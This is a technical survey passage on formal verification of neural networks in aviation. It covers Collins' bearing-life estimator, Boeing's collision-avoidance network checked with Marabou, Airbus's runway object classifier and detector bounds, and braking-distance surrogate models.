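Suppose the network predicts 120 hours for the recorded window and the engineer accepts a change of up to 10 hours. The verifier then searches X for a window with a prediction above 130 hours or below 110. If it shows that none exists, the estimate is stable around the recorded window.

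The competition version of the estimator has three kinds of property:

| Property | Inputs that may vary | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings, by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays close to its original value |
| Monotonicity | Readings shifted in one direction by 5% to 20% | The estimate does not move the wrong way |
| If-then | Given ranges of input values | The estimate lies in an expected range |

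The first kind is the same as local stability. The terms vary between fields, and Cofer used them differently again in his 2023 talk, where stability concerns small disturbances around the training data and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

Each robustness query varies at most 16 readings and leaves hundreds as recorded, so it covers only a few glitches. If each sensor contributes 20 or more readings to the window, none of these queries covers a sensor that reads too high throughout. The limit may be deliberate, because a few odd readings are probably noise and should not change the estimate much. But a rise that lasts for the whole window may be real wear, which should lower the estimate. A stability property that let too many readings vary would require the estimate to hold steady even when the bearing was wearing out.

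A network that always predicts 120 hours would satisfy both stability and monotonicity. The if-then properties rule out such a network because they require different estimates in different conditions. As with the ten ACAS Xu properties, an engineer specifies a range for each input and a range for the answer. To give an invented example, if every indicator is at the level of a new bearing, the predicted life must exceed some minimum. Wider input ranges make the proof cover more cases, but they also admit combinations that no real bearing produces, such as heavy vibration at one moment and none at the next. Collins returned to the choice of input regions in 2026.

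### How to encode monotonicity

Wear usually raises a condition indicator, so a higher indicator should never give a longer predicted life. Let C be the positions in the window that hold one indicator. In full, the requirement is that for every pair of windows x and x′,

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for i in C, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other i, then f(x′) ≤ f(x)

This property compares two runs of the network, while the standard verification problem concerns one run and a fixed set of allowed outputs. Until recently, competition entrants could not express it directly in VNN-LIB, the competition's file format for properties. Ladner and colleagues list properties that apply the same network several times among the gaps in the format's first version. The second version, released in 2026, can express them.

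The usual way round the problem is to carry out one of the two runs in advance. The engineer picks a test window x₀, runs the network on it once and treats the answer as a constant. For shifts of up to s, such as 20%, and indicators with positive values, the query becomes

for every x with x₀ᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ (1 + s)x₀ᵢ for i in C, and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every other i: f(x) ≤ f(x₀)

Only x varies now, so any verifier that accepts linear constraints can handle the query. The benchmark's monotonicity properties are local in this sense, since each is defined for a given point.

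The local version is weaker than the full requirement. Suppose the network predicts 120 hours for the recorded window, 80 hours when the indicator is 10% higher and 110 hours when it is 20% higher. The query from x₀ succeeds because both predictions are below 120. But the predicted life rises by 30 hours from the second window to the third, even though the bearing is in worse condition. A query starting from the second window would expose the fault, but the engineer will run it only if the test data contain a similar window.

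The property is also hard to verify numerically. The window x₀ is a corner of the region, and f(x) equals f(x₀) there, so for any network the property holds with no margin at that corner. A bound that is too high by a millionth of an hour fails to prove it, and a rounding error can produce a false violation. Allowing the estimate to rise by a few minutes would solve this without any practical loss.

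The full requirement can also fit a tool that takes one network, if the engineer builds a larger network from two copies of the original. One copy receives x, the other receives x plus a non-negative shift d in the positions C, and a final layer subtracts the first result from the second:

g(x, d) = f(x + d) − f(x)

The property is then g(x, d) ≤ 0. Both x and d can vary, so a single proof covers every pair of windows in the region. However, this doubles the number of neurons and makes the bounds much looser. If the estimate ranges from 90 to 120 hours over the region, interval arithmetic gives a difference between −30 and 30, though linear bounds are tighter.

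Engineers have altered networks to suit the file format in other cases too. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built on Stanford's small taxiing network, in which the allowed steering output depends on the aircraft's position. Version 1.0 of the format could not express this condition, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output side, plus a linear layer that does the comparison.

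Monotonicity is a good requirement only for indicators that rise with wear. Kurtosis, a common measure of how spiky a vibration signal is, tends to rise when the first pit forms in a bearing and can fall again as the damage spreads. A network that had correctly learned this pattern would violate a monotonicity requirement on kurtosis. An engineer therefore has to choose the indicators using knowledge of bearings that is not built into the verifier.

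Monotonicity requirements have spread to other kinds of network. In *Robustness Verification*, a talk in Toulouse that cites the Collins work, Ducoffe (2024) lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a requirement for surrogate models, which imitate slow engineering simulations.

### Proofs around test points

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, applied these ideas to the estimator. They wanted the estimator to be stable and monotonic everywhere, but replaced each global property with a set of local ones around points in the test data. They then wrote the local properties as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier.

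The method first uses abstract interpretation, the family of techniques that includes bound propagation, and then falsification by simulation. In the example above, the estimate has to stay between 110 and 130 hours. If the computed range of outputs is 113 to 128 hours, the property holds. If the range is 104 to 133, the result is open, and the engineer turns to simulation. A simulated window with a prediction of 107 hours is a counterexample that disproves the property.

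Combining the two steps settles more queries than either step alone, but the method is still incomplete. For example, if the computed range is 104 to 133 hours and the simulated predictions all lie between 112 and 127, the query remains unresolved.

Kirov and colleagues concluded from their numerical results that the approach can be applied to the estimator. This conclusion is about the method and is compatible with any mixture of proofs and counterexamples. They left an important question to future work: how well a set of local properties represents the global one. They proposed to collect empirical evidence on this and to derive mathematical bounds on the approximation.

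The gap is large because the input space has 400 or more dimensions. A robustness query that lets 16 readings vary and fixes the rest covers a thin slice of that space around one recorded window. Even with a thousand such proofs, a window from next month's flights will almost certainly lie outside every slice. The proofs are still better than ordinary tests at the same points, because each covers infinitely many disturbed versions of a window instead of one. But to extend the result to new windows, an engineer has to argue that the test data represent them, as with ordinary tests.

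### What the joint report with EASA claims

Collins Aerospace and EASA worked together from October 2021 to March 2023, and in April 2023 published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, known as ForMuLA. The bearing-life estimator was its practical demonstration.

Engineers check conventional avionics software by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and measuring how much of the code their tests execute, which helps to expose unintended functions. Cofer pointed out that neither check works for a neural network. A few tests can easily reach full coverage, and no single neuron or line of code corresponds to a requirement. The motivation for using formal verification was that a proof about all the inputs in a region addresses unintended behaviour more directly.

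According to EASA, ForMuLA found that formal methods can help to assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. These correspond to several key objectives in the agency's concept paper on machine learning, which was then a draft. The demonstration covered all three on the estimator. The engineers also assessed data quality, using statistical techniques.

The concept paper had a single objective, LM-11, for the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. The next version split it into LM-11 and LM-12, a change Collins credits partly to ForMuLA. The stability of the learning algorithm concerns whether training again, for example on slightly different data, would produce a similar network. Formally checking one trained network cannot establish this, because the proof applies only to that network's weights.

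Collins describes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for these objectives, meaning a way a manufacturer could expect to satisfy them. ForMuLA is more cautious. It recommends no specific method or tool, and EASA describes its aim as motivating opportunities from a theoretical perspective. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the partnership's goals. The claims therefore come from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome and a regulator exploring its options, so evidence from outsiders is useful.

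EASA names scalability as the main limit. It thinks the tools need further development before engineers can use them on machine-learning applications, and that high-dimensional models need more research. Similarly, in May 2023 Cofer considered the full set of assurance objectives feasible for simple networks with a few well-defined numerical sensor inputs, even in the most critical functions, but not yet for complex networks. The estimator falls between the two because it has hundreds of inputs, but they are numbers with a physical meaning. EASA expected ForMuLA to contribute to MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine-learning applications. EASA had launched MLEAP in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that specialises in validating AI.

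### Five years as a competition benchmark

Outsiders have tested the estimator every year since Collins entered it in the 2022 competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) include it with the same three networks and the same types of property, and it was still in use in 2026.

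In 2022, the top three tools, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, entered every benchmark, including the Collins one. Kaulen and colleagues list at least four entrants for it in 2025: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum. By then α,β-CROWN was settling every query. The rules limit a whole benchmark to six hours, so the 62 queries had at most about 350 seconds each on average.

This is strong evidence that scalability was not the obstacle for queries of this kind, at least by 2025. EASA's caveat from 2023 still applies to larger networks and to queries that let more inputs vary. The estimator is easier to verify than its neuron count suggests because few of its inputs vary. The competition organisers put the effective number of inputs at between 2 and 200, depending on the query, while a noise query on Boeing's obstacle classifier lets all 195,075 inputs vary. A verifier that halves the range of every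 free input has four smaller problems to solve when two inputs are free, and 65,536 when 16 are. Convolution also helps, because a disturbed reading affects only the first-layer neurons whose patch includes it, and the others in that layer keep a known value.

About a third of the queries in 2025 and 2026 ended in a counterexample, but this share is not the estimator's failure rate, because Collins varied the disturbances and input ranges to make some queries harder than others. A violation at 40% disturbance on 16 readings may be acceptable, since a network that ignored such large changes might also miss real damage. A violation of monotonicity at a 5% shift would be more worrying, because the network would be predicting a longer bearing life from a slightly worse reading. A maintenance engineer would learn far more from counts by property and disturbance size than from the total.

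### An avoidance network trained by trial and error

Cofer's talk also covered a study by Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev, presented at the 2023 NASA Formal Methods Symposium. They applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a Boeing network that plans turns to avoid another aircraft. The network had flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft, as part of the system in which separate software chooses between the network's plan and a conventional backup.

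Boeing's network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator, rather than by copying a table as the ACAS Xu networks did. In each simulated encounter, the network controlled an aircraft that performed like a Cessna 208 Caravan, in a square 20 kilometres wide, while an intruder flew straight at constant speed. The network lost points if the two aircraft came within 2,000 metres of each other and gained points for returning to the original route.

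The version in the study controls only the direction of flight. It has eight inputs, two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second to the left or right. It has about 4,800 weights and biases, roughly a third as many as a single ACAS Xu network.

Even so, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev had to adapt the problem in two ways. The output neuron uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that Marabou did not support. They removed it and converted each limit on the turn rate into a limit on the function's input, much as Kouvaros and colleagues did with the sigmoid in Boeing's landing network. The eight inputs are also not independent. The distance to the planned route equals the distance to the starting point multiplied by the sine of the angle to the destination, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints. They therefore fixed that angle in each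 query to make the relation linear, so each proof covers only one direction to the destination.

They then described six encounters and the reaction they expected:

| Encounter | Expected reaction |
|---|---|
| Head-on, collision imminent | Turn |
| Intruder approaching from behind | Turn |
| Side by side, same direction, close | Do not turn towards the intruder |
| Side by side, opposite directions, close | Do not turn towards the intruder |
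| Intruder close and approaching from the right | Turn left |
| Intruder far away | Stay on course, with no strong turn |

The network met expectations in only one of the six. Cofer summarises the positive result by saying that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. As an example of unintended behaviour, he reports that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

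A failed query means that Marabou found at least one such situation, though the network may still turn in others. Even one could be serious, because the simulated aircraft fly at 50 to 70 metres per second, and two flying head-on would close a gap of 2,000 metres in 14 to 20 seconds. In that time, the network's aircraft could change direction by at least 40 degrees if it immediately began turning at its maximum rate.

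The other failures vary in importance. An unnecessary strong turn when the intruder is far away wastes fuel and may confuse other pilots, but it is hardly dangerous in itself. The property that expects a left turn is debatable, because a pilot who gives way to traffic from the right would often turn right and pass behind it. As with the second ACAS Xu property, a violation may mean the property needs correcting.

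### Losing separation at the boundary

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev also wanted to know whether the network keeps the aircraft the required 2,000 metres apart. Checking this over whole flights is very hard, and in general no algorithm can decide the question for a network that controls a non-linear system. They looked only at the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, and checked whether the network's next turn lets the distance shrink.

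Let β be the angle from the aircraft's nose to the intruder, ψ the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, ω the turn rate and Δt the time step of one second. If v₁ is the aircraft's speed and v₂ the intruder's, the distance d changes at the rate

ḋ = v₂ cos(β − ψ) − v₁ cos(β − ωΔt)

The cosines would be a problem for Marabou, but they disappear if the speeds are equal. For an intruder on the right, with right turns counted as positive, the distance then shrinks exactly when

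ωΔt > ψ

The aircraft can turn at most 3 degrees in one second. If the intruder's heading converges or diverges by 3 degrees or more, no turn can change whether the distance shrinks in that second. The study therefore checked only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's decision matters. Marabou found violations for every intruder angle that the researchers sampled between 0 and 180 degrees.

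This result is compatible with the property that held, even though both concern aircraft flying in almost the same direction (here, within 3 degrees of each other's heading), because turning away is a weaker requirement than keeping the distance. Suppose the intruder is on the right and converging by 2 degrees. If the network commands a left turn at 1 degree per second, the aircraft turns away, but the distance still shrinks during that second. Keeping the distance would require a turn of at least 2 degrees per second.

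These violations are also mild. With nearly parallel headings and equal speeds of up to 70 metres per second, the formula gives a closing speed of at most about 7 metres per second, and in the example just given it is about 1 metre per second. The more dangerous encounters are the ones the check leaves out, where the aircraft converge steeply and a turn at 2,000 metres is too late to avoid losing separation. The network would have to start the turn earlier to prevent those losses, and a check at the boundary cannot show whether it does. The check also does not show that the aircraft would ever reach the situations that Marabou found.

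### What the failures reveal about the training

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev blamed the training. The simulator rarely produced encounters at exactly the minimum distance with nearly equal headings, so the network had little practice with them. They drew the same conclusion from the six encounters. The problem may be typical of learning by trial and error, because a network that gets better at keeping its distance sees fewer close encounters. A table doesn't have this bias because it includes close encounters whether or not a good pilot would get into them.

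Their robustness check gave uneven results. They tested, in five arbitrary situations, whether small changes to all eight inputs could reverse the turn. In one, a change of 0.02 was enough to turn a strong left into a right. The inputs are normalised, so this is probably 3.6 degrees for each angle and 2% of the aircraft's own speed for the relative speed. Sensor errors of this size could make the aircraft alternate between left and right turns.

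The three researchers suggested several remedies. Engineers could label each counterexample with the right manoeuvre, which is usually clear in these cases, and train the network on it directly. They could use the counterexamples as starting positions in the simulator, so that the network trains on rare situations. They could also work backwards from an unavoidable loss of separation to the last moment at which a turn would have prevented it, and train the network from there. These are proposals, and there is reason for caution, because Boeing's TaxiNet became worse overall after extra training on the intersection where it had failed. Engineers would also have to redo every proof for a retrained network, although this should take little computation for one this small.

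More training may not be enough to make the network turn in every head-on encounter. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so if it turns the aircraft left in some head-on encounters and right in others, there must be one in between where the aircraft flies straight on. A network that outputs a single turn rate must therefore turn the same way in every head-on encounter to satisfy "always turn". ACAS Xu avoids this constraint because it selects from a list of separate advisories and can jump from "strong left" to "strong right". The reward in Boeing's simulator did not favour either direction, although the rules of the air require both pilots to turn right.

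## Airbus's classifier of objects seen while taxiing, 2024

The Boeing avoidance network checked with Marabou had only 128 hidden neurons. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran Marabou on an image classifier with about 8,000. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, they set out to check the network's local robustness around 1,145 images, whereas the Venus studies of Boeing's vision networks had used 20 images each.

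### The network and its images

While taxiing, pilots have to manage the flight plan, the aircraft and anything that turns up on the tarmac. Airbus is testing several classifiers that could help by identifying objects in the way. The images come from Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL), a two-year flight test project that ended in 2020. Elboher and colleagues write that 400 flights recorded video, while Airbus (2020) put the number at about 450, out of more than 500 test flights.

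The team cut 224 × 224-pixel squares, each centred on one object, out of the high-resolution grey images and shrank them to 32 × 32. The network sorts them into aircraft, vehicles, people and "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly. Airbus does not plan to put this network into a product and is developing more robust ones.

Shrinking the images reduces the number of input values from 50,176 to 1,024, which makes verification much easier. It also changes what noise in a pixel represents, because each small pixel stands for 49 pixels of the larger square. If the shrinking averages those 49 pixels, random errors in the camera's sensor mostly cancel out, and only a disturbance that most of the pixels share can change the average much.

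### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

Marabou accepts a range for each input, which is enough to express a noise query. Elboher and colleagues handled brightness and contrast by putting an extra layer in front of the network, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio had done in 2018.

The brightness layer has one input x′ᵢ for each pixel and one more input, b, for the change in brightness. It passes on

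xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b

to the original network. To check one photograph, the engineer fixes every x′ᵢ at the photograph's own value and lets b vary between −β and β. The same extended network works for every photograph. If each x′ᵢ may also vary by up to ε, the query covers noise and brightness together.

The contrast layer has a single input, c, and passes on

xᵢ = μ + c(x′ᵢ − μ)

where μ is the average pixel value, 0.2585 on a scale from 0 to 1. With c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, every pixel moves towards the average or away from it. Both x′ᵢ and c appear in the formula as a product, and verifiers generally accept only linear operations, so one of the two has to be a constant. Elboher and colleagues fixed the photograph. The differences x′ᵢ − μ then become the weights of the new layer, which means that each of the 1,145 photographs needs its own network.

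They saw no immediate way to combine contrast with noise, because the noise would make x′ᵢ a variable again. Adding the noise after the change in contrast avoids this problem, because the formula is then μ + c(x′ᵢ − μ) + nᵢ, which is linear in c and nᵢ. If the noise is added first, multiplying it by c makes it at most 1 + γ times as large, so a proof with that slightly larger noise limit would hold in either order.

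### Finding the boundary without filling the grid

Elboher and colleagues tested five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5, which gives 30 combinations for each image. Larger regions contain smaller ones, so a counterexample at one level is also a counterexample at every higher level, and a proof at one level also covers every lower level. The proofs and counterexamples therefore occupy two connected areas of the grid. The verifier only has to find the boundary between them, which let the researchers avoid running most of the combinations.

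Here is an invented image with three noise levels and four brightness levels. The numbers give the order of the calls to the verifier, and the other results follow without a call.

| Noise | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.2 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1: proof | 2: counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
| 0.10 | proof | 3: proof | 4: counterexample | counterexample |
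| 0.05 | proof | proof | 5: proof | 6: counterexample |

The search starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. Call 1 produces a proof, which settles the whole column below it, so the search moves one step to the right. Call 2 produces a counterexample, which settles the rest of that row, so the search moves one step down. It continues in this way along the boundary and needs six calls for twelve results. (In the last row or column, the algorithm uses a binary search, which makes no difference in a grid this small.)

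Every answer removes a row or a column, so the Airbus grid should take at most ten queries per image. It took about twelve, or 13,231 in total, because a query that ends without an answer removes neither. Elboher and colleagues still deduced 59% of the results.

The saving in time was probably smaller, because the algorithm mostly skips quick queries. A proof for a large region replaces proofs for smaller ones, which would usually have been easier, and a counterexample in a small region replaces searches in larger ones, where counterexamples are more common. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), on which Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz worked, applies the idea of reusing results inside the solver. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that the solver has ruled out. If a combination is impossible over a large region, it is also impossible over any smaller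 region inside it.

Contrast is a single number, so a binary search over the nine levels is enough. Every image started at 0.5, where Marabou found 839 proofs and 306 counterexamples. The next queries used 0.7 for the 839 proved images and 0.2 for the other 306, and so on. This took 3,915 calls instead of 10,305, or 62% fewer.

### What Marabou proved

Each query had a limit of 6.25 hours (22,500 seconds) and each image had a total limit of 80 hours, so thirteen queries that ran to their limit would use up an image's time. The results for noise and brightness exclude 48 of the 1,145 images because they exceeded the 80-hour limit.

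| Noise radius | Brightness change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

These disturbances are large. A noise radius of 0.05 is almost 13 grey levels, and a brightness change of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white.

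Marabou settled every query that varied only the brightness, usually in little more than a minute. At a noise radius of 0.05, half of the queries remained undecided, but at 0.2 nearly all had a counterexample. Botoeva and colleagues had also found that queries on handwritten digits were hardest at middle radii, and this study has enough images to make the pattern clear. The hardest noise level was the lowest one tested above zero, so the results do not show how small the noise must be for proofs to become easy again.

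The results for contrast cover all 1,145 images:

| Contrast change γ | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1,009 | 136 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 490 | 654 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The paper states that no contrast query timed out, but its appendix lists five unknown results, including one at 0.8. Those five queries stopped after about 55 seconds on average, long before the time limit, so Marabou probably ended with an error rather than a timeout.

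Another number in the appendix must be wrong. At a noise radius of 0.05 and a brightness change of 0.5, it lists 52 proofs and 1,093 counterexamples. When the radius doubles to 0.1, it lists only 936 counterexamples, although every counterexample at 0.05 is also one at 0.1. The 52 and 1,093 add up to 1,145, the total before the 48 images were dropped, so somebody may have subtracted the proofs from that total and counted every undecided image as a counterexample.

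### Is the network really more sensitive to noise?

Elboher and colleagues concluded that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They found this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some noise by using filters and knowing the camera well, but they cannot predict the light on an airfield.

Any network is at least as vulnerable to noise as to brightness changes of the same size, because every noise region includes those brightness changes. Only the size of the difference is therefore informative, and it is very large. 958 images withstand any brightness change up to 0.5, but at most 772 withstand noise a tenth of that size, counting all the undecided images as robust.

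Over the whole brightness range, the number of proofs falls from 1,097 to 958 without noise, and from 235 to 52 with noise of 0.05. The appendix also describes the effect of brightness as minor, which is true only without noise. Real images have both kinds of disturbance, so the combined figures are more relevant.

The largest brightness and contrast changes also go beyond what a camera can record. The formulas do not limit pixel values to the range from black to white, so darkening an average pixel by 0.5 gives −0.24, where a real camera would record zero. In an overexposed photograph, the bright areas all become white while the dark ones keep getting lighter, so the image does not lie on the line that the verifier checked. The proofs at 0.5 are still useful because they cover every smaller change, most of which a camera could produce.

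Reducing the contrast with a value of c near 0 turns every photograph into almost the same grey square. At γ = 0.9, the range from black to white shrinks to about 25 grey levels. The network assigns a completely grey square to one of its four classes, so the 241 images that were still robust may come mostly from that class.

### The images that the network got wrong

The queries covered only the images that the network had classified correctly. Of all the images in the test set, 71% were both classified correctly and provably robust to a brightness change of 0.5. For a contrast change of 0.1, the figure was 82%.

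Robustness would be no advantage for the other 197 images. If the network labels a person "negative" and the label is stable, it will probably give the same wrong answer in the next few video frames, whereas a fragile error might disappear as the light changes. On a real taxiway, there is no label to show the pilot or the software whether a stable answer is among the correct 85% or the wrong 15%.

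Robust answers may be correct more often, because an image that confuses the network may lie close to the boundary between two classes. Running the same queries on the 197 images would test this. If a small shift in brightness changed most of the wrong labels, robustness would be some evidence that an answer is correct. Elboher and colleagues did not report such a test.

As with Boeing's obstacle classifier, some label changes are more serious than others, so an engineer could require only that the network never labels a person, vehicle or aircraft "negative". That would be easier to prove and more relevant to safety on a runway.

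### From labels to boxes

Each image in the taxiing study was centred on an object, so the object had to be located first, which object detection does by drawing a box around it. Noémie Cohen of Airbus, who also worked on the taxiing study, studied this problem for landing aircraft. In *PhD lightning talk* (Cohen, 2023), she said her doctorate, supervised by Airbus and ONERA, was on the formal verification of machine-learning systems with high-dimensional inputs.

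Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, measured a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The property requires the IoU to stay at or above a threshold, here 0.5, for every permitted disturbance of the image. The predicted box is compared with the true box rather than with the network's original prediction, so a stable prediction in the wrong place fails.

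The proof first uses bound propagation to calculate a range for each of the four edges of the predicted box, then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have. Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 pixels and each predicted edge may be off by up to one pixel. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives an overlap of at least 64 pixels and a predicted box of at most 144. Combining these gives a minimum IoU of 64/(100 + 144 − 64), or 0.36, which is too low for a proof. But the overlap is 64 pixels only when the predicted box is itself 64 pixels, so the two extremes cannot occur together.

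Cohen and colleagues avoided this by showing that moving any edge towards its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst one is 8 × 8 pixels with an IoU of 0.64, which proves the property. The check takes almost no time compared with the first step.

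They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of a runway at Reykjavík in clear weather, from distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles. The images have 256 × 256 colour pixels, so there are 196,608 input values. The network, which Cohen and colleagues call a toy model, has about 918,000 ReLU neurons and returns a single box. These are the results with CROWN for the first step:

| Disturbance | Size | Proved with interval arithmetic | Proved with the exact IoU bound |
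|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The percentages for noise and brightness fit a total of 36 images, not 40. Four may have been left out because the predicted box was already too far from the true one, in which case these figures share the taxiing study's restriction to correct answers. (The contrast percentages fit a total of 97 images, which is harder to explain.)

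The disturbances are far smaller than those in the taxiing study. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level. But Cohen and colleagues used only bound propagation, so the images it could not prove stable are undecided and may well be stable.

The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one distant image, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. This is partly because the same pixel error lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. The true boxes covered between 70 and 706 pixels, and an error of one pixel on every side reduces the IoU to 0.57 for a 10 × 7 box but only to 0.85 for a 27 × 26 box. Cohen and colleagues left open the distance at which a detector should have to be stable and the threshold to use.

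They also sketched how to combine their result with the Boeing network that finds the corners of the runway, by taking the smaller of the two tolerated disturbances. This is too simple, because the second network would receive a crop around the first network's box. When the box moves, every pixel of the crop moves with it, and a proof about faint noise does not cover that shift.

### Real detectors and moving cameras

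Detectors in practical use propose many boxes and then apply non-maximum suppression, which removes boxes that overlap a more confident one. The VNN-COMP benchmark for object detection uses a version of one such detector, YOLOv2, with a much smaller network at its core. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this version takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and returns 845 candidate boxes, and the property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. Ladner and colleagues describe the same reduced design in 2026. Researchers have since extended exact IoU bounds to versions of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, but only for images with a single object. *LipSSD* (2026) describes the formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

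Other researchers accept weaker guarantees so that their methods can handle larger networks. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* estimates the range of a detector's outputs under randomly distributed disturbances, then formally checks non-maximum suppression within that range. The result applies to practical YOLO models but holds only with a certain probability. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) instead adds a margin to each predicted runway box. Conformal prediction sets this margin from the detector's errors on a separate set of images, so that the enlarged boxes contain the runway in a chosen share of similar cases.

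The noise, brightness and contrast proofs do not cover camera movement. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) covers it for flat scenes such as a runway, where the camera's position and angle determine exactly how each point shifts in the image. As the camera turns, a pixel can change from black to white to grey, so its value follows a curve. The method encloses each curve between straight segments, using a limit on how steeply the curve can rise to guarantee that it never crosses them. Venus then verifies the network for all images whose pixel values lie between those segments.

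Durand and colleagues, who work for the aircraft manufacturer Joby Aviation and for Safe Intelligence, tried the method on a classifier that only decides whether a runway is visible. They trained it on the same public collection of landing images that Cohen and colleagues used, but did not train it for robustness. Venus certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. An aircraft on approach covers 10 centimetres in a few thousandths of a second.

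## Airbus's stress-prediction networks and Thales's satellite fault detector, 2020 to 2025

Airbus could check its taxiing classifier only on labelled photographs, because no formula gives the right answer for every image. A surrogate model, a network trained to imitate a slow simulation or a large table, avoids this problem because engineers can run the original on any input and compare the two answers. The ACAS Xu networks are surrogates for a table, and Airbus has also trained surrogates for simulations of braking distance and structural stress.

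### Why replace a simulation?

Engineering simulations model the physics in detail, and the authorities have validated some of them. But they need more memory, computing power and time than is available on board an aircraft, so engineers mostly use them during design. A surrogate neural network needs only a few matrix multiplications per answer. In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk on Airbus's work, Ducoffe (2022) says surrogates have about 50,000 parameters, compared with two to six million for computer vision networks.

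When a network imitates a simulation that the authorities trust, the manufacturer still has to show that using the network instead is safe.

### A braking distance that must not be too short

Runway overrun warning systems need an estimate of how far the aircraft will roll after touchdown. If the estimate is too long, the pilot may abandon a landing that would have been fine. If it is too short, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, therefore defined safety as overestimating the reference. With f for the reference model and g for the surrogate, the surrogate is safe at level 1 − ε if

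P(g(X) ≥ f(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

where X is a landing drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

Ordinary training does not produce such a surrogate because it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Airbus's network underestimated the distance in 55% of test cases. The simplest remedy is to add a fixed amount t to every prediction. If the worst shortfall in a set of calibration samples is 30 metres, adding 30 metres removes every shortfall in that set.

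It is harder to bound how often the shifted surrogate will predict too low a value on new landings. If the shift is fixed in advance, Bernstein's inequality limits the true failure rate to the observed rate plus a small margin. But the engineers use the calibration samples to choose t, so they cannot apply the inequality directly to the same samples. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta derived a version of the bound that holds for all shifts at once, including one chosen using the samples.

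They trained on 544,000 samples and calibrated on another 181,000, which guaranteed a failure rate of at most 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. On 181,000 further test samples, the measured rate was no more than 0.00001, or at most one failure. The guarantee came from a general bound that is somewhat loose here. A direct calculation for the largest of 181,000 independent shortfalls would have guaranteed a rate of about 1 in 8,700.

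Shifting reduces accuracy. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to between 94 and 142, depending on the training method. The lowest error, 94, came from a training objective that already included an estimate of the shift. Even then, the typical error was about four times as large as before the shift.

### How the guarantee differs from a proof

The figure of 1 in 2,500 comes with a second probability, δ, set to 10⁻⁹. This is the chance that the calibration samples were so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false. It does not measure how often the surrogate is wrong, though it is easily confused with the 10⁻⁹ failure rates that appear in aviation safety.

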